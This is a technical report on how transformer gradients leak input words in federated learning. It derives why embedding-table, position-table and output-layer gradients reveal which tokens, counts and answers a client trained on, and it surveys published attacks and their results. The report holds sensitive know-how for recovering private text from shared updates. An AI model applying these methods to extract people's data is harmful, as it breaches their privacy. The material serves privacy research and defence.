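# Why transformer gradients leak input words: the word-embedding and attention-layer channels

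## How a language model turns text into a gradient, and who sees it

Gradient inversion is the reconstruction of training data from a gradient. Training software computes a gradient each time it runs a batch of examples through a model. For each weight (an adjustable number inside the model), the gradient gives the rate at which the loss, a measure of the model's error, changes when that weight changes. The software then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In several common arrangements, the gradient leaves the machine that holds the data, but the data stay there. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that the data can be reconstructed from the gradient, although people had long thought this arrangement was safe. They recovered images almost pixel for pixel and sentences nearly word for word by gradient matching, which means adjusting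 a dummy input until its gradient resembles the observed one.

Text can also leak more directly. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and some parts of a transformer's gradient are just weighted sums of the vectors that represent the input words. Following one sentence through the model and back shows where these sums come from.

### From a sentence to a loss

A transformer operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a fixed list of V tokens called its vocabulary. If each word in "the test came back positive" is one token, the software replaces the sentence with five whole numbers, each giving a token's position in the list.

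The model next looks up each token in the embedding table E, which has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, where d is the model's hidden size. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) gives a vocabulary of about 128,000 and a hidden size of 8,192 for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, so the table alone has about a billion entries. The example sentence uses five of its rows. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the same lookup as a multiplication. The token becomes a row of V numbers, where V is the vocabulary size, with a 1 at the token's place and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this row by E gives the token's row of the table. Software can skip the multiplication, but describing the lookup this way helps explain a property of models that use the table only for input. In these models, the table's gradient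 is zero in the row of every token that did not occur.

A row of E is the same wherever its token stands in the sentence, so the model needs a separate source of position information. The simplest method is to add a row from a second table, which has one row per position, to the token's row. Other models introduce position later, in each layer's attention computation. Many models also rescale each vector (layer normalization) before passing it on. The resulting vectors form a matrix Z, the input to the first attention layer, with one row per token (here 5 by d). The model has processed each token separately up to this point, so the fourth row of Z depends only on the word "back" and, in some models, its position.

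Attention mixes information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each row of Z into a query, a key and a value; the queries, for example, are Q = ZW_Q. To update the vector at "positive", the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token it may attend to, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key, and applies a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the sum of the value vectors with these weights, multiplied by one more matrix. If "test" gets a large weight, the new vector at "positive" carries information about both words. Real models run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. The original transformer had a hidden size of 512 and eight heads, each with queries of 64 numbers. Side by side, the eight query matrices form a 512 by 512 matrix, which can be treated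 as a single W_Q when analyzing the gradient.

After attention comes the feed-forward layer, which again handles each token separately. It has three parts: a linear layer, a simple non-linear function, and a second linear layer. For both attention and feed-forward, the model adds the layer's output to the vector that went into it. The two layers together make a block, and according to Jurafsky and Martin, models usually have 12 to 96 or more blocks.

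A model that predicts text multiplies the final vector at each position by a d by V matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Often this matrix is the transposed embedding table (tied embeddings). The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the next token after "the test came back" is "positive" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss there is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The loss for the sequence is the average over its positions.

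### Decoders, encoders and two training tasks

Predicting the next word is trivial for a model that can already see it. The original transformer, from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), therefore used a causal mask to block attention to later positions in its decoder, the half that produced text. The mask adds minus infinity to the attention scores for those positions, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. The other half, the encoder, had no such mask.

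Most later models keep only the encoder or the decoder of the original transformer. In a decoder such as GPT, a causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones, so in "the test came back positive" the vector at "came" depends only on "the test came". In an encoder such as BERT, that vector depends on all five words from the first attention layer onwards. In both kinds of model, tokens attend only to tokens in their own sequence, even when several sequences share a batch. The causal mask helps anyone trying to rebuild a sentence from a gradient, because they can work from left to right and check each guess before making the next.

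The gradient also depends on the training task. Companies usually pre-train large models on next-token prediction and then fine-tune them on a smaller, more specific set of texts. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2024) notes that fine-tuning can use next-token prediction again or another task, such as classification. For classification, the developer replaces the output layer with a small one that scores each label, such as "complaint" and "no complaint", and the model gives one answer for the whole sequence. In next-token prediction, the words of the text are both the input and the correct answers, so they enter the gradient at both ends of the model, whereas in classification the correct answer is a single label. *DAGER* (2024), which presents an attack of that name on language models, therefore treats classification as the harder case for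 the attacker.

### The outer-product rule

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient, starts from the loss and applies the chain rule layer by layer towards the input. For each number a layer outputs, it finds how much the loss changes when that number changes. The list of these values for one token is that token's error signal at that layer.

Consider now a linear layer with weight matrix W, for example the one that makes the queries. For a single token with input vector z, the j-th output is y_j = z_1W_1j + z_2W_2j + … + z_dW_dj. The weight W_ij enters the output only through y_j, and a change of one unit in W_ij moves y_j by exactly z_i. If δ_j is the error signal at y_j, the gradient for W_ij must be z_i times δ_j. Written out as a grid for all i and j, these products are the outer product of z and δ. Every token passes through the same W, so the contributions of the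 tokens add up:

G = z₁ᵀδ₁ + z₂ᵀδ₂ + … + z_Tᵀδ_T = ZᵀD

Here T is the total number of tokens in the batch's B sequences, Z is the T by d matrix of vectors that enter the layer, D is the matrix with one error signal per row, and G is the weight gradient. The weight gradient of a linear layer is the sum over tokens of the outer product of each token's input vector and error signal. *DAGER* states this rule for linear layers in general, and *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the query projection, with analogous identities for keys and values. When the loss is an average, D includes the division by the number of examples.

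Every column of G is a weighted sum of the input vectors, with the error signals as the weights. For example, suppose two tokens have input vectors (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and error signals (0.5, −1) and (2, 0). The first column of G is 0.5 times the first input vector plus 2 times the second, which gives (0.5, 2, 3). The second column is −1 times the first input vector plus 0 times the second, which gives (−1, 0, −2). A token whose error signal is zero at some layer contributes nothing to that layer's gradient.

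Many layers also add a bias, a constant for each output, and the gradient of the bias is the sum of the error signals alone. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, use this in an attack on images. Dividing a column of G by the matching entry of the bias gradient, if that entry is not zero, gives a combination of the inputs whose coefficients add up to one (some may be negative). This narrows down where the inputs can lie. Their formulas use rows where this report uses columns, because they multiply by W from the other side.

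The observer can't read the inputs directly from the gradient G, because G is the product of Z and D, and infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same product. Mixing the rows of Z in any reversible way and undoing the mixing in D leaves G unchanged. Identifying the true vectors therefore takes additional information. For text, the vocabulary provides it, since before the first attention layer each row of Z can take only one value for each combination of token and position.

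### Federated learning

This matters because gradients sometimes leave the machine that computed them, as they do by design in federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train models on what people type and photograph without collecting it. A server sends the current weights to participants, called clients. Each client computes an update on its own data and returns only the update. The server combines the updates into new weights and starts the next round.

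The clients can be phones or whole organizations. The 2019 overview *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues) lists Google's Gboard and Apple's QuickType keyboards among the products that used federated learning. It puts a typical round with phones at 50 to 5,000 devices, and a typical collaboration between organizations such as hospitals or banks at 2 to 100 members.

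What the server receives depends on the variant. In the simpler one, FedSGD, each client sends the gradient of the loss on its local data. In Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, each client takes several training steps and sends back the resulting weights, which the server can subtract from the weights it sent out. After a single step with step size η, the difference is η times the gradient, so an observer who knows η can recover the gradient. After several steps, the difference is a sum of gradients, each computed at slightly different weights, and the outer-product rule holds for each gradient separately.

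McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. The first claim is a theorem, but the second is less reassuring for short texts. Five tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 carry at most 85 bits, while a single d by d weight gradient at a hidden size of 8,192 has 67 million entries, which is ample room to encode the whole message. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem in a footnote to the same paper, warning that for a model whose features are word counts, the non-zero gradients reveal exactly which words the user entered.

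Some systems add secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates. If the clients send gradients, the rule still holds because the sum also has the form ZᵀD, with the tokens of all clients stacked in Z. The protocol therefore raises T and hides which client wrote which text.

### Who is watching

An honest-but-curious observer follows the training protocol but tries to learn the data from the updates it sees. Avent and colleagues describe such a server as one that can inspect every message it receives, in all rounds, but cannot tamper with the training. The server already has the architecture, weights and vocabulary because it distributes the model, so it lacks only the text.

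A malicious server can change the model's weights or architecture so that individual examples stand out in the gradient. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of attacks and defenses, adds that the server can also distort the training process. These attacks can extract much more than an honest-but-curious observer can, but Kalikman et al. and Bouros and Liavas both note that a client who inspects the model may notice the change. The chapters below are mainly about the honest-but-curious observer, who does not alter the model or the training process.

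The line between the two is not always clear. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), which studies image models, the server does not interfere with training, but it chooses the architecture beforehand and includes trainable position embeddings that make the clients' data easier to retrieve. The paper classes this server as honest-but-curious because the embeddings also improve the model and operators would plausibly adopt them anyway. This fits the letter of the definition, since somebody has to choose the architecture, but a server that chose it to make the data leak would be hard to call honest.

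The observer can also be one of the participants. A client receives the weights in every round it takes part in, and it can compare two successive versions to work out the combined update of everyone who contributed in between. If there are only two participants, it can subtract its own share to get the other's. Zhu and colleagues point to training without a central server, where participants send gradients directly to their neighbors and any of them could be the attacker.

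### Scoring a reconstruction

Researchers mostly measure the success of an attack on text with ROUGE, a family of scores that Lin (2004) introduced for comparing automatic summaries with human ones. ROUGE-1 measures how many single tokens the recovered and true texts share, ROUGE-2 measures how many pairs of neighboring tokens they share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in both in the same order, with or without gaps. If the true text is "the test came back positive" and the attacker recovers "came back the test positive", ROUGE-1 is 1.0 because all five words match, ROUGE-2 is 0.5 because two of the four pairs match, and ROUGE-L is 0.6 because the longest shared sequence contains three of the five words.

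A high ROUGE-1 with a low ROUGE-2 therefore suggests that the attack recovered the words but not their order. Both scores weight every token equally, even though some words are more sensitive than others. If the original text is "the test came back positive" and the attacker recovers "the test came back negative", ROUGE-1 is 0.8 even though the test result is wrong.

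## How the embedding table's gradient lists the words used

In most weight matrices of a transformer, every token contributes to the same entries of the gradient, so an observer has to separate their contributions. The embedding table is easier to read because each token has its own row. If a model uses the table only for input, an observer can identify the tokens in a batch by checking which rows of the table's gradient are not zero. If the model also uses the table to score output tokens, the observer needs an extra step, which the next chapter covers.

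### The row rule

The lookup is a linear layer, because it amounts to multiplying a row with a single 1, at the token's place, by E. The outer-product rule therefore applies, with these rows stacked in a T by V matrix X:

G_E = XᵀD

The outer product of one such input and its error signal δ_i is a V by d matrix of zeros, except for a single row that holds a copy of δ_i. Adding up these matrices over all T positions gives, for token v,

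row v of G_E = the sum of δ_i over all positions i where token v stood

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) give the same formula in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*. For a token that did not occur, the sum has no terms and its gradient row is exactly zero, since changing an embedding row that the model never looked up cannot change the loss.

A token that did occur usually has a nonzero row in the gradient. The row is zero only if the error signals at the token's positions cancel in all d entries, which practically never happens when d is in the hundreds, or if every one of those signals is zero, which happens in one common case described below.

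This derivation doesn't depend on the layers after the lookup, so the leak also affects older kinds of language model. Shrikanth and colleagues point out that the list stays exact for any number of tokens in the batch and any hidden size, which is not true of the attacks on attention layers.

### A six-word example

Suppose an encoder has d = 2 and a vocabulary of six words: "a", "bit", "cat", "dog", "man" and "the". It learns to classify the sentence "the dog bit the man", and backpropagation produces these error signals at the five positions: (0.4, −0.1), (−0.2, 0.3), (0.5, 0.1), (−0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.5). These numbers are invented, but almost any other values would produce the same pattern of zeros in the embedding table's gradient.

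| Token | Positions | Row of the gradient | Size of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| bit | 3 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.51 |
| cat | none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| dog | 2 | (−0.2, 0.3) | 0.36 |
| man | 5 | (0.2, −0.5) | 0.54 |
| the | 1 and 4 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 |

The observer sees only the third column, and can conclude that the sentence used "bit", "dog", "man" and "the" and did not use "a" or "cat". "The" is the only word used twice, but its row is the smallest non-zero one because it is the sum of two error signals that partly cancel.

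With next-token prediction in a decoder, the row for "man" would be zero too. No word follows "man", so the loss has no term at that position, and the causal mask stops every earlier position from attending to it. The last token of a sequence is therefore missing from the list unless it also occurs elsewhere in the batch or the software puts an end-of-text token after it for the model to predict. Similarly, in BERT's training task, the software replaces some words with a special mask token and the model has to guess them. The hidden words are used only as correct answers, so they add nothing to the gradient of the input rows.

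Shrikanth and colleagues measured how complete the list is in practice. Their observer is a client who works out the average gradient of four other clients, each with 32 movie-review sentences of up to 16 tokens. On Pythia-160M, a decoder with separate input and output tables, the non-zero rows identified 866 of the 921 different tokens in the reference set, with no false entries. Many of the other 55 were probably missed because they appeared only at the end of a sentence.

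### Early attacks with nothing but the list

McMahan and colleagues had already warned of this kind of leak for models whose inputs are word counts. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018), Melis, Song and colleagues described it for embedding tables and built attacks that exploit it. In their experiments, the attacker is one of the participants. Their "words" include other discrete items that a model looks up in a table, such as the places where users of the app FourSquare checked in.

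The simplest attack tests whether a particular text was in the training data. The attacker records the list of words used in each batch and checks whether any single list contains every word of the text. This test never misses a text that was present, because the text's words are all on the list for its batch. But it raises a false alarm when the words all appear in a batch, scattered across other texts.

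Melis and colleagues ran the test on Yelp reviews of doctors, with a vocabulary of the 5,000 most frequent words, and on FourSquare profiles, with the 30,000 most popular locations. They measured precision, the share of reviews or profiles flagged by the attacker that were in the training data. For the reviews, precision fell from 0.92 with batches of 32 to 0.75 with batches of 128 and 0.62 with batches of 512. For the profiles, it fell from 0.99 with batches of 100 to 0.91 with batches of 500 and 0.62 with batches of 2,000. Batch size matters much less for the profiles, presumably because two people's favorite places overlap less than two reviewers' everyday words.

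In another experiment, participants trained a model to predict each doctor review's score, and the attacker tried to infer the doctor's specialty, which was unrelated to the task, without needing a particular text in mind. The attacker computed gradients on its own labeled reviews, trained a simple classifier on the resulting word lists, and used it to identify the specialty in the other participant's batches almost perfectly. The most telling words were mostly obvious, such as "pregnancy" and "ultrasound" for obstetricians or "depression" and "sessions" for psychiatrists. An attacker who knows that a participant's latest batch contained such words has learned something sensitive, even without reconstructing any sentences.

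Word lists can also identify authors. Using about 16,000 reviews by Yelp's ten most prolific reviewers, Melis and colleagues tested how well an attacker could detect which batches included a given author's reviews. They measured this by AUC, the probability that the attacker's classifier ranks a random batch with the author's reviews above a random batch without them (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Even when the author had written only 30% of the reviews in such batches, AUC was above 0.95 for all ten authors. When up to 30 participants pooled their updates, AUC stayed high for some authors, probably because they combined words in ways that nobody else did.

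These results have two limits. The attacker needs suitable training texts, which for author identification means a good sample of the author's known writing. And if the attacker sees only the sum of several participants' updates, they may learn that somebody trained on psychiatric reviews without learning who. Outside information can sometimes identify the participant, for example if the telltale words first appear just after someone new joins.

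### The list as a first step: FILM

Later researchers have mostly used the word list as a starting point for recovering whole sentences, so the experiments by Melis and colleagues are still the most direct evidence of what a list reveals by itself. *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced FILM, an influential example of the newer approach, in which the attacker is an honest-but-curious eavesdropper between one client and the server. FILM first collects the tokens whose rows in the embedding gradient are non-zero, then searches for fluent sentences made of them. The chapter on word order covers this search.

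Gupta and colleagues tested the first stage on GPT-2, a decoder with 117 million weights, using batches of 16 sentences from Wikipedia. Without any defense, precision and recall were both 1.00, meaning the list contained every token in the batch and no others.

The row rule predicts a result close to this for a table used only for input. But GPT-2 uses one table for both input and output, which makes nearly every row of the combined gradient non-zero. Collecting the non-zero rows would therefore return almost the whole vocabulary, with very low precision. The perfect scores make sense only if the attacker can see the input part of the gradient separately or has some other way to tell used rows from unused ones. Shrikanth and colleagues worked with GPT-2's combined gradient and found nearly all the tokens, but with a precision of only 0.21.

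FILM also finds the length of the longest sentence in the batch. The same derivation applies to GPT-2's position table, so row p of its gradient is the sum of the error signals at position p over all the sequences in the batch. Rows for positions that no sentence reached are zero, so the last non-zero row marks the end of the longest sentence (or one token before the end, if the last token has no error signal). Models without a position table don't leak length in this way.

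### What the rows leave open

Even a perfect list of the tokens used omits how many times each one occurred, what order they came in, and how they were divided into sentences.

The size of a row is a hint about how many times its token occurs. If the error signals at the token's positions point in similar directions, the row grows in proportion to the number of occurrences. If the directions are unrelated, it grows more slowly, roughly with the square root, and with only two or three occurrences the signals can largely cancel, as they did for "the" in the example. Over many tokens, the hint works well. In *Decepticons*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2022) calculated how much one token contributes to the row sizes on average. They then assigned occurrences to tokens one at a time, subtracting this average from the token's row size each time, until the total matched the known number of tokens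 in the batch. On GPT-2, after a cutoff to separate used rows from unused ones, the resulting list was 93.1% accurate for 13,824 tokens of Wikipedia text. *Decepticons* is mainly about a malicious server, but this step works on an unmodified model.

Gupta and colleagues made their sentence search avoid repeated word pairs instead of using counts, and found that this worked about as well as knowing the true counts.

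The list also lacks word order, which is a bigger gap. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" produce the same list, and even an observer who knows that "the" occurred twice is left with 60 possible orders. A sentence of 20 different words has more than two quintillion, although a language model can rule out most of them as nonsense. Zhu and colleagues called the leak from the embedding table "shallow" for this reason. *Two Models are Better than One* (2022) reported the same problem with Google's keyboard model, whose final layer leaked the typed words without their order.

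The list also covers the whole batch. If one sentence is "Anna has diabetes" and another is "Ben has asthma", the observer learns both names and both illnesses but not who has which. When the update combines contributions from several clients, the sentences may come from different people.

Besides showing whether a token was used, each row contains d numbers that depend on the token's context, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would normally produce different numbers in the same four rows. These differences can help an observer confirm a word order, but the observer has to propose it first. Shrikanth and colleagues run a candidate sentence through the model, compute the rows it would produce and compare them with the observed ones. In their example, "the cat sat on the mat", the predicted row for "the" is the sum of the error signals at positions 1 and 5. If the sentence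 was in the batch, its predicted rows should fit the observed rows with about the same scaling factor for each word, apart from interference from other sentences that share those words.

If the model has a position table, the gradients from a single sentence can also reveal where a word appeared. In the six-word example, row 2 of the position table's gradient would be (−0.2, 0.3), the same as the row for "dog", because both hold the error signal at position 2. In a larger batch, each position row adds up signals from many sentences, so this simple comparison no longer works.

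### When the observer sees weight changes

Often the observer has only the change in the weights, not the gradient itself. That change also depends on the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes.

Many optimizers apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The rows of unused tokens then change too, so the observer can't find them by looking for zero changes. One step of plain gradient descent with step size η and decay rate λ changes an unused token's row by −ηλ times the row itself. This factor is the same for all unused tokens, so the observer, who knows the old table, can identify them by looking for rows that have only shrunk by that factor.

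*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes a family of transformers for molecules, whose vocabulary includes many tokens that rarely or never appeared in the pre-training data. Weight decay pulled these tokens' rows towards zero. In fine-tuning, the largest changes to the table matched what was new in the data. For example, training on organometallic compounds moved the rows for d-block metals. The researchers were studying what the model had learned rather than attacking it, but the result suggests that the data can leave a recognizable mark on the table even after many steps.

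An optimizer with momentum moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, so a row keeps moving for a while after its token has disappeared from the data. If the server applies momentum, a participant who compares successive models gets a list that mixes this round's words with those of earlier rounds. An observer who has followed the training from the start can undo the mixing. When the running average is m_t = βm_{t−1} + g_t, subtracting β times the previous average leaves the new gradient g_t. A server that receives each client's gradient directly doesn't have to undo any mixing from momentum.

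Adam, a widely used optimizer, also divides each entry of the update by a measure of that entry's recent size. In the first step, this leaves little more than each entry's sign. When Shrikanth and colleagues had the server use Adam, the number of sentences they recovered exactly fell from 100 of 128 to none. They caution that a method designed for Adam might still succeed. The observer should still be able to recover the word list, because an entry with a gradient of zero gets an update of zero in that first step. Adam mostly destroys the relative sizes, which the observer would need to estimate counts and check sentences.

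Several local steps make most channels harder to read, but not the list of words. If a token never occurs in the client's data, its row receives no gradient at any step, so without weight decay it ends the round unchanged. The observer gets one list of all the words the client trained on in that round, and loses only which step used which word. Shrikanth and colleagues varied the number of local steps and the learning rate over 20 settings and found that their recovery of sentences, which starts from this list, did not change.

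### Large batches and rare words

Adding more text to an update protects clients more than any of these complications, but it protects common words much better than rare ones. If we treat an update's tokens as independent draws, a token that makes up a fraction f of ordinary text has a 1 − (1 − f)^T chance of occurring at least once among T tokens. With T = 2,048, a token that makes up one in a thousand has an 87% chance of occurring, so an observer who detects it learns almost nothing about the client. A token that makes up one in ten million has about a 0.02% chance, so an observer who finds that its row is not zero learns something specific about the people behind the update.

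Melis and colleagues saw how much rare items matter when they tested a smaller vocabulary as a defense. On FourSquare data, keeping only the 1,000 most popular locations instead of 30,000 lowered the precision of their membership test from 0.91 to 0.52. It also lowered the model's AUC on its own task, predicting a user's gender, from 0.64 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. On a set of student reviews, cutting the vocabulary from 4,000 words to 500 lowered the test's precision only from 0.94 to 0.82. Even fairly common words can apparently identify a text when the batch is small (12 reviews in that experiment).

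*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rare strings. It examines whether the vocabulary of a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, reveals which datasets its developers built it from. The paper shows that, under a simple model of how strings enter the vocabulary, the best evidence that a dataset was used comes from tokens that are frequent in that dataset but rare in general, because common strings would be in the vocabulary anyway. The attack doesn't use gradients, but the same statistical reasoning applies to a list of non-zero rows.

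Fowl and colleagues consider the list alone a lesser threat to privacy when a large update combines many users. That seems right for ordinary vocabulary, but less so for names. In the experiment by Melis and colleagues, the words that best identified a doctor's specialty included two company names, "SimonMed" for radiologists and "Edgepark" for urologists. Their model had one row for each whole word. A modern tokenizer would probably split such names into pieces that also occur in other words, and the observer would have to work out which pieces belong together. But a name common enough to have its own token, or one with an unusual piece, is still visible in a single row.

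## What the output layer reveals, and models that use one table for input and output

A model that predicts text ends with a layer that scores every token in the vocabulary, and this layer's gradient depends on which tokens were the correct answers. In next-token prediction, the answers are the words of the text, so the observer gets a second word list in addition to the one from the input rows. But many small models use the same table for input and output, so the observer sees only the sum of the two gradients.

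### The gradient of the output layer

Let h_t be the final vector at position t, and write the output matrix as a table with one row per token, like the embedding table. The score of token v at position t is the dot product of row v with h_t, plus a bias b_v in some models. With the softmax written out, the loss at that position is

loss_t = −(score of the correct token) + ln(sum of e^score over all tokens)

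Raising the score of token v by a small amount raises the second term at the rate p_t(v), the probability that the model gives to v. If v is the correct answer, the first term also falls at the rate 1. The error signal at v's score is therefore p_t(v) − 1 for the correct token and p_t(v) for any other. The outer-product rule then gives

row v of G_out = the sum over all positions t of (p_t(v) − 1 if v is the answer at t, otherwise p_t(v)) times h_t

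Shrikanth and colleagues derive the same formula. A softmax probability lies between 0 and 1, so the correct token has a negative error signal and every other token a positive one. The signals at each position sum to zero, so the correct token's signal is as large as all the others combined. If the model gives the correct token, "positive", a probability of 0.2, that token's signal is −0.8. In a vocabulary of 128,000, the other tokens share +0.8, or about 0.000006 each on average.

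The signal shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the word. When the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.99, the signal is only −0.01, so the output layer exposes an unexpected name much more than the second half of a stock phrase.

In "the test came back positive", the model predicts "test" from "the", "came" from "the test", and so on. The output layer therefore reveals "test", "came", "back" and "positive", but not the first word (unless the software puts a start token before it). The input rows reveal every word but the last, so the two lists together cover the sentence. Shrikanth and colleagues use the output gradient to find candidates for the last word. Among the tokens missing from the input list, they take the 256 with the largest output rows, and allow their search to use these only as the last token of a sentence.

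When a model is trained to classify text, the output layer reveals labels such as "complaint" but none of the text. BERT is trained to predict words hidden from its input, so its output layer reveals just the words missing from the input rows. Fowl and colleagues suggest using these words to fill the gaps in the recovered text.

### Counting words with the output bias

Some output layers add a bias to each token's score. As with any bias, the gradient of b_v is the sum of the error signals alone:

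gradient of b_v = (sum of p_t(v) over all positions) − n_v

Here n_v is the number of times v was the correct answer, and the sum of probabilities is v's expected count under the model's predictions. The formula holds if the software adds up the losses. If it averages them, the observer must first multiply the gradient by the number of positions.

Suppose a token is the answer at 3 of 10 positions. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 gives every token a probability of about 0.00002 at every position. The trained models in the table give this token a probability of 0.4 at the three positions where it is the answer, but differ in the probability they give it at the other seven.

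| Model | Probability at the 3 positions | Probability at the other 7 | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | −2.9998 |
| Trained, expects the token only where it occurs | 0.4 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Trained, expects it elsewhere too | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.3 |

With the untrained model, the observer can round the gradient to the nearest whole number and read off the count. With the first trained model, the observer can conclude from −1.8 only that the token was the answer at least twice, since each occurrence lowers the gradient by at most 1. With the second trained model, the gradient is positive, so an observer who looks for negative values would miss the token.

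The third case is common for ordinary words. A well-trained model's expected counts are right on average, so the gradient for a word like "the" fluctuates around zero and is often positive even in batches that contain it. The expected count for a rare word is close to zero, so one unexpected occurrence produces a gradient near −1. The observer can partly correct for the expected counts by running the model on similar public text to estimate them, then adding them back.

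*Two Models are Better than One* tests the method on the next-word model from Google's keyboard, a recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) with a vocabulary of 9,502 words. In one example, the model takes a single training step on "learning online is not so private" with a step size of 0.001. Only the biases of those six words move in one direction, each by between 0.000994 and 0.000998. Dividing by the step size gives 0.994 to 0.998, which is one occurrence of each word minus a small expected count. The published table gives these changes a minus sign, but by the paper's derivation they should be positive, because gradient descent raises the bias of a word that the user typed. An observer working from weight changes should therefore look for increases.

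The same study recovered words from sets of 16 to 256 text messages, and neither the size of the set nor the length of local training made much difference. The main limit was the model's vocabulary. The model maps names and slang outside it to a single "unknown" token, so the attack can't recover them. The messages had only four words each, so even the largest set had about 1,000 words. With much longer texts, the expected counts of common words would have mattered more.

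Fowl and colleagues estimated word counts from the output bias with more than 99% accuracy. They used the same step-by-step assignment for GPT-2, but applied it to row sizes because GPT-2 has no output bias. They generally started from randomly initialized models, for which the method works best, so accuracy might be lower for a trained model.

### Recovering the answers without a bias

Without a bias, the observer has to infer the signs of the error signals from the rows of the output gradient. This is easy for a single prediction, because every row is a multiple of the same vector h_t, and the correct token's row points the opposite way from all the others. It is harder in a batch, because each row combines many such vectors.

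One method for image classifiers looks for gradient rows with a negative entry. It assumes that the final vectors have no negative entries, so only a correct label's row can have one. Dang, Thakkar and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing and Protecting Labels in Distributed Training*, tested the method on two image models with batches of ten. On ResNet50, which meets the condition, it found almost exactly the right labels. On EfficientNetB0, which doesn't, its precision was 1% because it flagged nearly every possible label. A transformer's final vectors also have negative entries, so the method wouldn't work for language models either.

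Dang and colleagues developed a test that makes no assumption about the final vectors. Consider a model with four tokens that makes two predictions, with "cat" as the first answer and "dog" as the second. The invented error signals are:

| Token | First prediction | Second prediction |
|---|---|---|
| cat | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| dog | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| man | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| the | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each row is a point in the plane. The vertical axis separates "cat" from the other three points, and the horizontal axis separates "dog" from the other three. No line through the origin separates either "man" or "the" from the other three.

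The observer can't see these points directly, because the gradient mixes the error signals with the unknown final vectors. But a standard matrix factorization (the singular value decomposition) recovers the points up to a linear distortion, such as a rotation or a stretch. Under this distortion, lines through the origin remain lines through the origin, and points on the same side of a line stay on the same side, so the observer can run the test on the distorted points. With S predictions, the points lie in S dimensions and the line becomes a flat surface with S − 1 dimensions. For each token in the vocabulary, a linear program checks whether such a surface exists.

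Every correct answer passes this test, since its error signal is the only negative one at its position. A token that was never an answer can also pass by chance, so the list may have false entries. The list doesn't show how many times each token was an answer, but the rank of the gradient gives the total number of predictions. The method requires the number of predictions to be smaller than both the hidden size d and the number of possible answers. The first condition limits the amount of text in an update, and the second rules out, for example, a sentiment classifier with two labels.

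Dang and colleagues tried the method on a speech recognizer, where the input is a recording and the answers are the words of its transcript. The model had a vocabulary of 16,000 word pieces, and the 402 test recordings had transcripts of up to 50 characters. From the gradient of a single recording, the method recovered the exact set of word pieces in the transcript for 98.8% of recordings with an untrained model, 95.5% after 4,000 training steps and 93.3% after 10,000. Its only errors were extra word pieces that were not in the transcript. Gradient matching, which they ran only on the untrained model, recovered the exact set for 1.8% of recordings.

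When one training step combined eight recordings, the method still found every set exactly. With eight successive steps on one recording each, the share of exact sets fell to 16%, although the method still found 86% of the word pieces. For these combined updates, the researchers supplied the true number of predictions because estimating it from the rank had become unreliable. In the eight-step case, the estimate was off by about eight on average.

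### When one table does both jobs

In a model with tied embeddings, the software adds the input and output gradients of the shared table before the client sends them. The observer sees

row v of G_E = (sum of δ_i over positions where v was the input) + (row v of G_out)

The input part of the gradient is zero for a token that did not occur, but the output part is not, because the softmax gives every token some probability at every position. If the model in the six-word example had been a decoder with tied tables, the gradient rows for "a" and "cat" would not have been zero.

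The gradient can still reveal which words a text contains when the model uses one table for input and output. In next-token prediction, nearly every word of the text is both an input and an answer, so both parts of the gradient mark the same words. An observer who only wants a word list can therefore look for large rows, instead of non-zero ones, without separating the two parts. Fowl and colleagues did this with GPT-2 before estimating how often each token appeared. They took the logarithm of each row's size and kept the tokens more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The resulting list of distinct tokens was 97.1% accurate.

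The size test produces predictable errors. It can flag a token that never occurred, because a token the model strongly expected in many places still gets a large row. It can also miss a word the model predicted well, because the output part of that word's row is small, though the input part may still reveal it. The observer also has to choose a cutoff that suits the number of distinct words in the batch, which they don't know in advance.

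Shrikanth and colleagues try to isolate the input part using another layer. Their method is for models in which a block's attention and feed-forward layers work in parallel on the block's input. In the first block of such a model, the feed-forward layer's input at each position depends only on the token there, so the observer can calculate it for every token in the vocabulary. They then solve for each candidate token's total error signal by least squares, finding the values that best reproduce the feed-forward layer's gradient. This calculation doesn't use the output table's gradient. A token with a total near zero was probably not an input.

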